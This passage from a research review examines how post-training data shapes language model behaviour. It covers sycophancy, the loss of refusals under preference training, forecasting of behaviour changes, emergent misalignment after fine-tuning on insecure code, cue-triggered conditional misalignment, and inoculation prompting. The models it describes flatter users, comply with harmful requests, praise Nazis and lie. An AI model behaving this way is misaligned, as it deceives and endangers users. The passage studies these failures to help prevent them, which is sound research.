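| Validating the user in personal advice and similar behavior | Yang and colleagues | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
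| | | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |
| Dropping a correct multiple-choice answer | Blank and colleagues | OLMo 3 | Not reported | 12 | 32 |

In all nine of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This suggests that preference training often starts with a model that is already sycophantic, so a study of whether honesty or flattery is instilled first may need to start before preference training. But the sycophancy may still have come from preference training, because models that had been through it generated much of the fine-tuning data.

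Blank and colleagues' result for OLMo 3 looks very different, partly because "sycophancy" covers several behaviors. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separated two of them across 13 models. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But base models mostly kept a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Post-trained models gave up such answers more often, and already did so after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced this behavior in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

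Yao and colleagues also show why the share of changed answers can be misleading. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts its preference by more than the original answer's lead. Post-training made these leads about 2 to 20 times as large, so a model could change its answer less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

The preference data can explain why DPO has opposite effects in different models. For half of OLMo 3's preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the preferred answers, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged. Almost none of the comparisons involved a user disputing a fact, and Blank and colleagues found no overt sycophantic agreement in them. Instead, the difference between the two models was slight but present throughout the dataset.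 This could still affect training, because under Im and Li's formula a small difference that recurs in every pair does not average out, but Blank and colleagues did not test that explanation.

They did test the role of the two writers. Across 15 pairs of writers, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the OLMo 3 data, the DPO-trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% with the original labels. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. When they rewrote Tülu 3's preference data with the same two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the model's sycophancy instead of slightly reducing it. A developer could have measured both writers' sycophancy before training, but would have found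 nothing wrong by inspecting the individual comparisons.

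## Forecasting behavior changes from a whole dataset

Measuring the two writers' sycophancy before training would have helped only a developer who already suspected sycophancy. A preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and training on it may change behaviors that nobody thought to test. The forecasting task is therefore to predict, from a model and a whole dataset, which behaviors training will change, in which direction and by how much.

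Two groups published attempts to forecast behavior changes from a whole dataset in mid-2026, both using data from OLMo 3. Ai2, the institute that makes OLMo 3, has published the model's training data, recipes and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved during training (Ai2, 2026). Researchers can therefore change one part of the process and measure the effect instead of guessing from the finished model.

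### Why attribution is not a forecast

Training data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to something the finished model does. One common technique, influence functions, estimates how much a single document affected the model's answer to a particular question. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that used it to trace a model's social reasoning.

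Attribution can help repair a model. During DPO, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with certain harmful requests that it had refused before. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that removing the comparisons flagged by a probe and retraining cut this behavior by 63%, while swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%. But the researchers needed a trained model and a known behavior before they could start.

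A list of influential examples also doesn't explain why the behavior changed in one direction and not the other. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (July 2026) describes how OLMo 3 began to validate a user's psychosis after DPO. The comparison with the highest attribution score favored complying over refusing, as expected, and the one with the lowest score favored refusing. The scores can't explain why the first kind of example prevailed, because any behavior will have a most influential example and a least influential one.

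Suppose 400 comparisons each push a model toward complying with a strength of 2, and 600 each push it toward refusing with a strength of 1. The net effect is 200 toward complying. If only 200 comparisons favored complying, the net effect would be 200 toward refusing, but the top of a list sorted by strength would look the same.

Adding up all the attribution scores would give a forecast, but this assumes that each example has the same effect whatever else is in the dataset. That assumption fails when cues compete.

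### Comparing answers feature by feature

Bhalla and colleagues built their forecast from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the supervised part of Dolci, the post-training data for OLMo 3, and then trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the fine-tuned model. They then ran both networks over Dolci's preference data, about 260,000 comparisons.

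The global version of the forecast looks for concepts that the data favor or disfavor:

1. Group the features that tend to occur together. This produced 814 feature clusters, each representing a broader concept.
2. Group the comparisons by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer is preferred. This produced 512 groups, typically of about 400 comparisons.
3. For each comparison and feature cluster, count the features that appear only in the preferred answer, subtract those that appear only in the rejected one, and divide by the number of features in the cluster. Call the result u.
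4. For each group and feature cluster, calculate Δ, the average u inside the group minus the average u in the other groups.
5. Keep the results that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data, and rank them by size.

For example, suppose a cluster has 20 features related to refusing. If two of them appear only in the preferred answer and eight only in the rejected one, u is (2 − 8)/20 = −0.3. If u averages −0.3 in a group of comparisons about weapons and −0.05 elsewhere, Δ is −0.25. The forecast is that training will make the model refuse less often when the subject is weapons.

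Subtracting the average elsewhere matters because if preferred answers are longer throughout the dataset, almost every feature would otherwise seem favored. Step 2 ignores the labels because groups chosen for their differences would be certain to show differences.

The prompt-specific version first selects the comparisons whose prompts most strongly express some concept, then checks whether their preferred answers differ from the rejected ones in an unusual way. This can distinguish data that reward refusing dangerous requests from data that reward refusing ordinary requests for advice.

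### Checking the forecasts against a trained model

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model with DPO and measured how the features in its answers to Dolci prompts changed from before training to after. The global forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (an R² of 0.9), and the prompt-specific forecasts accounted for 58%.

These figures come from a favorable test, which used the same features as the forecast and took its prompts from the training dataset. They therefore do not show how well the method predicts behavior on unfamiliar prompts. They are also correlations, which could be high even if every forecast were twice as large as the actual change.

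Refusals offered a more independent test. The analysis found many comparisons in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request and the rejected answer refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the work, notes that many of these requests used a fictional setting as an excuse. The researchers therefore expected DPO to weaken the model's safeguards, and standard safety tests confirmed this. They found the same loss in three other models:

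| Model | Preference data | Harmful responses before DPO | Harmful responses after DPO | Harmless requests answered before DPO | Harmless requests answered after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolci | 15.7% | 21.7% | 88.8% | 98.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Dolci | 12.0% | 13.2% | 89.6% | 98.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Dolci | 9.0% | 14.3% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Tülu 3 | 7.4% | 19.7% | 88.4% | 97.6% |

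All four models became more likely to answer harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which suggests a general drop in refusals. The forecast was right about the direction of the change but did not include an estimate of its size. Training on the same preference data raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.0 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.2 in OLMo 3 7B, so the size of the effect depends on the starting model.

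There is also good evidence that the flagged comparisons caused much of this loss. When the researchers removed the 5% of comparisons that most favored complying over refusing, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful responses after DPO was 15.6%, almost the same as before DPO.

The prompt-specific forecasts identified some behaviors that few developers would have tested. On 100 prompts about sensitive topics, the number of made-up links rose from 37 to 412 after DPO. The model also praised users more when they asked confused questions about physics. Its average score for this rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale, while general tests of sycophancy showed little change and would have missed it. The model also complied more often with requests for fan fiction in which characters kill fish by passing gas in a pond, and it became better at recognizing which benchmark a description referred to.

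These were among the most striking results from a much longer list, so they don't show how often such forecasts are right. The causes are also less clear than for refusals. Removing the comparisons that the method had linked to the fan fiction, about 0.3% of the data, left the behavior slightly stronger (3.91) than after ordinary DPO (3.87). Before DPO, it was 3.26. Removing those linked to benchmark recognition did not help either. A forecast can therefore be right even if the examples behind it are not the main cause. For the fan fiction, the researchers found a much larger set of similar examples in the supervised data, and suggest that other comparisons may have amplified what the model had learned from them.

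Goodfire also reports that the method detected references to goblins that the researchers had planted in the data. This is a useful check, but an unusual word is much easier to detect than a subtle change in judgment. Goodfire is building the method into a product, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

### Ranking changes in 265 values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tried to forecast values, meaning considerations such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health that influence a model's answers to subjective questions. The study used 43,960 questions, each setting two of 265 values against each other. A language model judged how strongly each answer favored or opposed the two values, and the researchers converted these judgments into a score for every value. The scores are similar to the Elo ratings that Brown and Young gave to objects in a maze.

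The study measured OLMo 3 7B after pretraining and each later stage. The largest changes came during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and during DPO. An earlier round of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning had less effect, and reinforcement learning had the least. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning changed little because it rewarded only answers that could be checked automatically, not answers that people might prefer. Safety-related values strengthened during supervised fine-tuning, which included safety data, then weakened during DPO. The weakening agrees with the loss of refusals that Bhalla and colleagues found.

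To forecast these changes, the study represented each value k as a vector v_k, based on example answers, and each training example i as a vector d_i. With N training examples, the forecast is:

change in value k ∝ v_k · (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_N)/N

The result is large when the average training example points in the same direction as the value. For DPO, d_i can be the difference between the model's representations of the preferred and rejected answers. Its average is then the quantity from which Im and Li calculated priority levels. The study compared three ways to obtain d_i:

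| Method | Vector for a DPO example | Vector for a supervised example |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Preferred answer minus rejected answer, as the model represents them | Dataset's answer minus the model's own answer, as the model represents them |
| Gradients | Change in the model's activations that would reduce the loss | The same |
| Text embeddings | Difference between the answers, as a separate text model represents them | The same kind of difference |

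The researchers compared the ranking of values by forecast change with the ranking by actual change. They did not interpret the forecasts individually, because all the value vectors might share a component that nearly any dataset would match. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an earlier short paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels, used activations and reported a rank correlation of 0.741 for OLMo 3's DPO stage.

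The later study covered more models and datasets and had mixed results, though most correlations were positive. Activations were the most consistent method overall and worked better for DPO, but text embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning. One dataset of buggy code weakened some safety-related values. Text embeddings could not predict this, apparently because they captured only ordinary programming questions, but activations gave a moderate correlation. This supports Goodfire's argument that forecasts should use the model's own representations of the data.

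The methods failed on both of OLMo 3's supervised stages, including the instruction stage, which had some of the largest changes. One possible reason is that the activation method compares the dataset's answers with the model's own, and a model that has only been pretrained doesn't yet answer like an assistant. Its answers may be a poor baseline for measuring what the data will teach.

### One change or hundreds

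A correlation across 265 values could reflect one successful forecast rather than many. In the original test, the answers that most strongly favored some values were consistently refusals. For example, a model could show respect for intellectual property by refusing to help copy something. If DPO only made a model refuse less, all these values would fall together, and a method that predicted only that change would appear to have predicted hundreds of changes.

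Most of the change in OLMo 3's values during DPO came from the model becoming less likely to refuse. Sun and colleagues concluded that their method had probably detected this simpler change.

For the later study, the researchers wrote a second test with questions that did not prompt refusals. Values linked to refusals in the first test still tended to change together, though less strongly. Some underlying preference for caution may affect many values even when the model doesn't refuse. Training on one value can also alter others directly. Arora, Schluter and colleagues note in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* that instilling certain values can make a model more sycophantic.

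The forecasts did contain some information beyond refusals. In some cases they matched the actual changes better than a ranking based only on each value's link to refusals did. They could also predict whether refusals would rise or fall, which such a ranking cannot do. Even so, the researchers call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect their approximations were too simple.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicts behavior changes by adding a representation of the dataset to the model's activations and then asking the model a question. If the data would create a preference for an animal, for instance, the altered model may name that animal as its favorite. The method doesn't rank values against each other, and it is limited because someone has to know which question to ask.

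### When the average is enough

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also tested whether the average of a dataset determines its effect. Fine-tuning OLMo 3 on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, made it safer than fine-tuning on the whole collection. DPO on the less safe half of a dataset about helpfulness made the model less safe than DPO on all of it. In both cases, half the data had a larger effect than the full dataset because the removed examples had been offsetting the rest.

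Training on only the opposing half produced smaller and less predictable changes, so the average direction of a dataset is not enough to predict its effect. The strength and consistency of the examples also seem to matter, and the forecast does not measure them.

A dataset's effect also depends on the starting model. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a smaller version of OLMo 3's preference data, every d_i changed sign, so the activation forecast reversed exactly. But in actual training, the swapped data strengthened values linked to refusing, while the original data produced smaller and less predictable changes. OLMo 3 had already learned to be cautious during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcing that caution was apparently easier than undoing it.

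In another case, training on a preference dataset about harmlessness made the model less safe, although the forecast was that it would become safer. The forecast was based on the preferred answers being safer than the rejected ones. It didn't account for the answers the model would have written itself, which were much safer than even the preferred ones.

The two forecasting methods have different strengths:

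| | Dolci feature comparison | OLMo value study |
|---|---|---|
| What it forecasts | Changes in clusters of internal features | The order of 265 values by size of change |
| Behaviors it can find | Any that the features capture | Only values on the list |
| How researchers scored it | R² on prompts from Dolci | Rank correlation on separate test questions |
| Result | 0.9 overall and 0.58 for specific prompts | Mostly positive, with 0.741 for DPO in the earlier paper |
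| Main uncertainty | Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts | How much it predicts besides refusals |

The difference between 0.9 and 0.741 says little about which method is better, since the two numbers measure different things on different tests.

Both methods rely on averages, which work well for behaviors that appear throughout a dataset. In the value study, forecasts based on 1% of the data were about as good as those based on all of it. A random 1% of Dolci's preference data would contain about 2,600 comparisons, enough to detect a widespread tendency, but only two or three of them would come from a group that makes up 0.1% of the data.

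Rare behaviors also have little effect on the full average. Suppose preferred answers differ from rejected ones by 0.05 in formality throughout a dataset, and by 1 in flattery in 0.1% of comparisons. The averages are 0.05 for formality and 0.001 for flattery, so formality looks 50 times as important, even though flattery might change far more on the relevant prompts. Conditional behaviors can disappear from the average completely. If the preferred answers refuse dangerous requests and comply with an equal number of harmless ones, the average change in refusals is zero.

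Examining each kind of prompt separately solves this problem but leaves less data. A group containing 0.1% of Dolci has about 260 comparisons, so the random error in its average is about 30 times as large as for the whole dataset. The group may also be too small to change the model noticeably. Both could help explain why the prompt-specific forecasts were less accurate.

### Following values during training

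Neither study forecast the order in which behaviors change within a stage. They compared models before and after training, so they would miss any behavior that appeared and then faded, as reliance on the spurious cue did in the two-cue example.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at many points during post-training. They asked 550 questions about 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They calculated two quantities for each stance:

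drift magnitude = probability at the end − probability at the start

drift time = steps taken to come close to the highest or lowest probability / total steps

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that extreme value. Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised neutrality by only 0.01 but raised support by 0.15. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, so the models seem to have copied the stance of their data.

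Preference training on standard datasets had less effect. The researchers describe the changes as minimal, but a few were larger. For example, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and by 0.27 with SimPO, a variant of DPO. According to the researchers, the changes were generally small because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values and differed mainly in style.

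To test this, they created 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. When the supporting answers were preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model toward opposition, which it had rarely expressed before, but opposition did not become its main stance. A reliable forecast therefore depends on knowing the training algorithm and the starting model as well as the data.

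These results may also explain why DPO changed little in this study but a lot in OLMo 3. Some of Dolci's comparisons contrast complying with refusing, which is a much larger difference in values than a change of style. The two studies also measured different things, and a drop in refusals could alter many of the 265 value scores without changing a model's opinion on immigration.

The measurements are too coarse to establish which opinions changed first. All the drift times reported for abortion, immigration and climate change during preference training are multiples of 0.07, so the checkpoints were probably about 7% of the stage apart. With PPO, support on all three topics reached its extreme at 0.21. Drift time also measures when a change is nearly complete, not when it begins. Testing a forecast of which opinions change first would require closely spaced checkpoints, especially at the beginning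 of supervised fine-tuning.

*Value Dynamics* measures a model after every round of training and applies equations from biology to the results. It starts with versions of Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B trained to seek risk or write insecure code. In each round, the model writes six answers per prompt, a judge keeps the two it prefers, and the model trains on those. The breeder's equation, which biologists use to predict the effect of selection, relates the change in the model to the difference between the selected answers and the full set. If 40% of all the answers seek risk but 55% of the selected ones do, the difference is 15 percentage points. If the model then becomes 6 points more risk-seeking, the ratio of the change to the difference is 0.4. If this ratio were stable across rounds, researchers could use it to forecast the next round's change from the judge's choices.

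Researchers have found that simpler behaviors emerge in a consistent order during pretraining. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions first followed the frequency of individual words, then of short sequences, then of longer ones. This order held across three architectures and two training datasets. No published study appears to have found a similarly consistent order for values in post-training.

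## Why narrow training can teach a broad trait

Training can also change behavior that appears nowhere in the dataset, as when buggy code weakened some of OLMo 3's safety-related values. In a more extreme case from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in response to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

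### The original experiment

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% on 48 others. The researchers had picked the eight because they produced interesting behavior, but had fixed the 48 in advance, so 6% is the fairer estimate. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

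*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that did not have the same effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Flawed code alone therefore does not explain the result. It seems to matter that the assistant gave the flawed code to someone who had not asked for it.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. Every dataset produced broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did.

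### Two explanations of the same data

Every example in the insecure-code dataset fits both "behave badly when writing code" and "behave badly everywhere", just as every training level in CoinRun fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". Most people would expect the model to learn the narrow rule, because it describes the data more exactly.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule shows why this expectation may be wrong. Suppose a general cue is present in every prompt, and a code cue is present only in prompts about code. In training, both cues always accompany bad behavior, so they share a total strength of 1 in proportion to their salience. If the general cue is four times as salient, it gets a strength of 0.8, and 80% of the learned tendency carries over to unrelated questions. If training also included ordinary questions with good answers, the general cue would fall to 0 and the code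 cue would rise to 1, because only the code cue distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

This is only a sketch, but experiments with mixed data partly support it. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o fine-tuned on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful, harmless chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25%.

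The model had therefore learned to misbehave in many ways, not just to write insecure code, whenever a prompt resembled the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. It might suggest stealing cargo when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

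"Narrow" can therefore mean that the model misbehaves in few situations or that it misbehaves in few ways. The good examples limited the situations but not the kinds of bad behavior, so an ordinary safety test can miss the problem. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code also gave misaligned answers when the questions contained cues from its training.

### Why the broad solution is easier to reach

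*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), by Anna Soligo and colleagues, compares the broad and narrow solutions and measures efficiency by how much the parameters have to change. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) explain in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that the broad solution needs a smaller change and is more stable, meaning that small disturbances to it raise the training loss less. Reddy and colleagues add that the broad solution has a lower loss and more influence on how the model handles text like that used in pretraining.

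Efficiency is closely related to salience. In the sketch, a general cue with an input of 2 is four times as salient as a code cue with an input of 1. Producing an output of 1 takes a weight of 0.5 on the general cue or 1 on the code cue. The broad solution therefore needs a weight change half as large, and gradient descent from the original weights will favor it.

A KL penalty, which penalizes a model for departing from the original model's predictions, can suppress the broad solution. But Soligo and colleagues found that the misalignment spread after only a little further training without the penalty. This is good evidence that ordinary training favors the broad solution even when the model starts from a narrower one.

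Kaczér and colleagues found that a KL penalty prevented broad misalignment but also kept models from learning the narrow bad behavior. Mixing in carefully selected examples of good answers worked better, because the models could still learn the narrow behavior. This fits the sketch, in which good answers to other questions separate the two rules.

In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, suggests why training may favor the broad solution. A chatbot plays the character of an assistant, and fine-tuning changes that character. An assistant that is malicious when writing Python but ethical in everything else would be strange, and pretraining text rarely if ever contains such a character. A generally malicious assistant is more familiar, so it may be the more probable explanation of the data. Evans says researchers do not yet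 have a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific behaviors.

Reinforcement learning provides some support for this idea. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers in narrow areas, and it became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

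### Misalignment during training

If the broad solution is the easiest way to fit the data, models that fit the data better should be more misaligned. In most of their tests for *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment on other questions rose as the loss on the narrow training data fell.

They also tested whether a different learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes over time, could lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, then looked for runs that had both lower loss and better alignment than another run. On 320 questions about harmful behavior, the largest such alignment advantage was 1.5 points out of 100. It was about 16 points on a set of only 24 questions, but these gaps shrank as the number of questions grew, so they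 were probably mostly noise.

This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' result but is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested schedules on only one model and dataset, and the runs may all have reached the same solution. Changing the schedule also adds no examples that contradict the broad rule.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to suggest the opposite. Among the models that became misaligned after training on insecure code, the average model had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before broad misalignment appeared, so the narrow skill came first. With reckless medical advice, broad misalignment appeared much earlier, at about 39% progress.

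However, Schreiber and Goldstein counted misalignment as absent until it was statistically significant, so they could have missed a small early increase. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used a more sensitive measure, the probability a model gives to a prewritten misaligned answer compared with an aligned one. The first training step's effect on this measure, calculated separately for each question, correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes seen later in training. The tendency may therefore begin to grow immediately and become visible only later.

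Nadaf's measure can help predict which questions will be affected, but it is much less useful for comparing datasets. A first training step on harmless chat data pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code did, so the measure does not help predict whether a dataset is dangerous.

Whether narrow training teaches a broad trait depends on the model as well as the data. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code consistently misaligned only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Training on medical advice misaligned all 12, and larger models were more misaligned. Larger models may learn a broad trait more easily because they represent it better, but these experiments did not measure the models' representations.

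### Predicting where misalignment spreads

Emergent misalignment affects some questions more than others, and a model's internal activations before fine-tuning can help predict which ones. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations for each test question and measured their size along 150 random directions. They then fit a simple statistical model to predict the fine-tuned model's score on each question from these measurements. It explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores on held-out questions. But fitting it required the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so developers could not use it before fine-tuning.

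*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler predictor, the distance between a question and the average training prompt in the model's representations before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models behaved worse on questions closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the closer questions were not already much more likely to get bad answers.

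The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the response to a single question. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from each model's best-performing layer. In three of the four datasets, closer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which could account for part of the correlation. Distance also did not predict the effect of adding a few random tokens (words or word fragments) to a question, which could change the model's behavior substantially.

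| Study | Measurement before fine-tuning | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Activations along 150 random directions | Score on each question | R² of 20% to 50% |
| Li and colleagues | Distance from the average training prompt | Average score of a group of questions | Average rank correlation of −0.73 |
| Nadaf | Effect of the first training step | Later shift toward misaligned answers | Correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 |

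Li and colleagues also tested the effect of similarity by changing the format of the training data. They rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions that returned the same advice, and insecure code as conversations in which a user asks for advice. The test questions were ordinary conversation, so they resembled the advice format more closely. Datasets in the code format produced about half as much misalignment on average as datasets with the same content in the advice format.

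This is better evidence than the correlation, but a model trained on code may also answer ordinary questions with code. Wang and colleagues note that graders do not count such answers as misaligned, so part of the drop could come from the grading.

Other superficial properties of the data can affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed differences in response length.

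### The disagreement over personas

Several studies attribute emergent misalignment to personas, characters that a model learned to imitate in pretraining. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. Strengthening one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination.

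Nadaf looked for such a structure before any fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed identical answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. The difference in activations between the two prompts was similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing this shared component throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same rank had almost no effect. However, the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, so the experiment did not isolate the cause of the broad misalignment.

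Li and colleagues dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to a general evil persona. If it did, they argue, a model told to be evil should behave like a fine-tuned one. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and bad behavior was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code, but only −0.08 when a prompt told the original models to be evil. OLMo 3.1 was an exception, with a correlation of about −0.65 in both cases.

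Different datasets can change a model in different ways. In OLMo 3.1, the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on medical and financial advice, but almost unrelated after training on medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing that model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

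These results are strong evidence against a single evil persona that every dataset activates equally. They don't rule out several personas, or one that appears only in certain contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues propose. A persona that depends on context could become more active as a question gets closer to the training data, which would also explain the correlation with distance.

The dispute is harder to settle because models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which bad behaviors have increased. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found this after testing eight models, fine-tuned on 13 datasets, for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. The paper describes the cause of misalignment spreading beyond the narrow training as contested, partly because each explanation rests on different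 models, data and training methods.

### Simplicity inside the model

Emergent misalignment is consistent with the simplicity hypothesis, but it shows that people can misjudge which solution is simpler. A pretrained model already represents harmful behavior, but to limit that behavior to code, it must also learn an exception. The broad trait can therefore be simpler for the model to learn, even though it looks more complex to a person.

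As with extractability, researchers therefore need to measure inside the model, before training, how easily it can learn each solution. Soligo and colleagues' measures explain why the model learns the broad solution, but they compare solutions that training has already found. Li and colleagues' distance can be calculated before training, but it predicts which questions will be affected more than others, not whether a dataset will cause broad misalignment.

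A stronger test would estimate how large a change the narrow and broad solutions each require for many new datasets, then use those estimates to predict which datasets will cause misalignment to spread. The datasets should include some for which the model is expected to learn the narrow solution. If the prediction is that misalignment will spread in every case, even perfect accuracy would be little evidence that the measure of ease works.

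## Changing what is learned by changing the competition

If a model learns a trait because the trait explains its training data, supplying another explanation should make it learn less of the trait. The educational version of the insecure-code dataset may have worked this way, because the users' requests already explained the flawed code. In October 2025, two research groups described inoculation prompting, a general method based on the same idea. Developers add a request for the unwanted trait to the prompt during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The model then shows the trait much less than a model trained on the same answers without the request.

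### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to short math problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model picked up both habits and kept them in unrelated conversations. In a second run, they began every training example with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that prompt, the model almost never spoke Spanish, but it still often wrote in capitals. A prompt about capitals had the reverse effect.

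The separation was not always complete. In GPT-4.1, the prompt about Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the model inoculated against Spanish wrote capitalized English in 35% of its answers under one neutral prompt, and in 75% when they added "Be concise." The measured size of the effect can therefore depend heavily on the test prompt.

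Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code. The models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed, so the prompt had mainly suppressed the broad trait. Another prompt, which mentioned errors in the code, also worked, but a very similar placebo prompt without that mention did not.

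Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a spurious feature. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and other reviews always had low ones. They then reversed this pattern in the test data. When the training prompts asked the model to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance, it regained most of the accuracy lost to the spurious feature. Prompts that named a different feature were much less effective.

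Small changes in wording could also matter. In a task that taught sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave." Suppressing sycophancy doesn't necessarily make a model correct the user. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes a version of this task designed to prevent shortcuts, in which inoculation rarely led to genuine corrections.

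### Blocking by one prompt, overshadowing by another

Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's general behavior. This resembles blocking, with the inoculation prompt as the established cue and the rest of the context as the new one.

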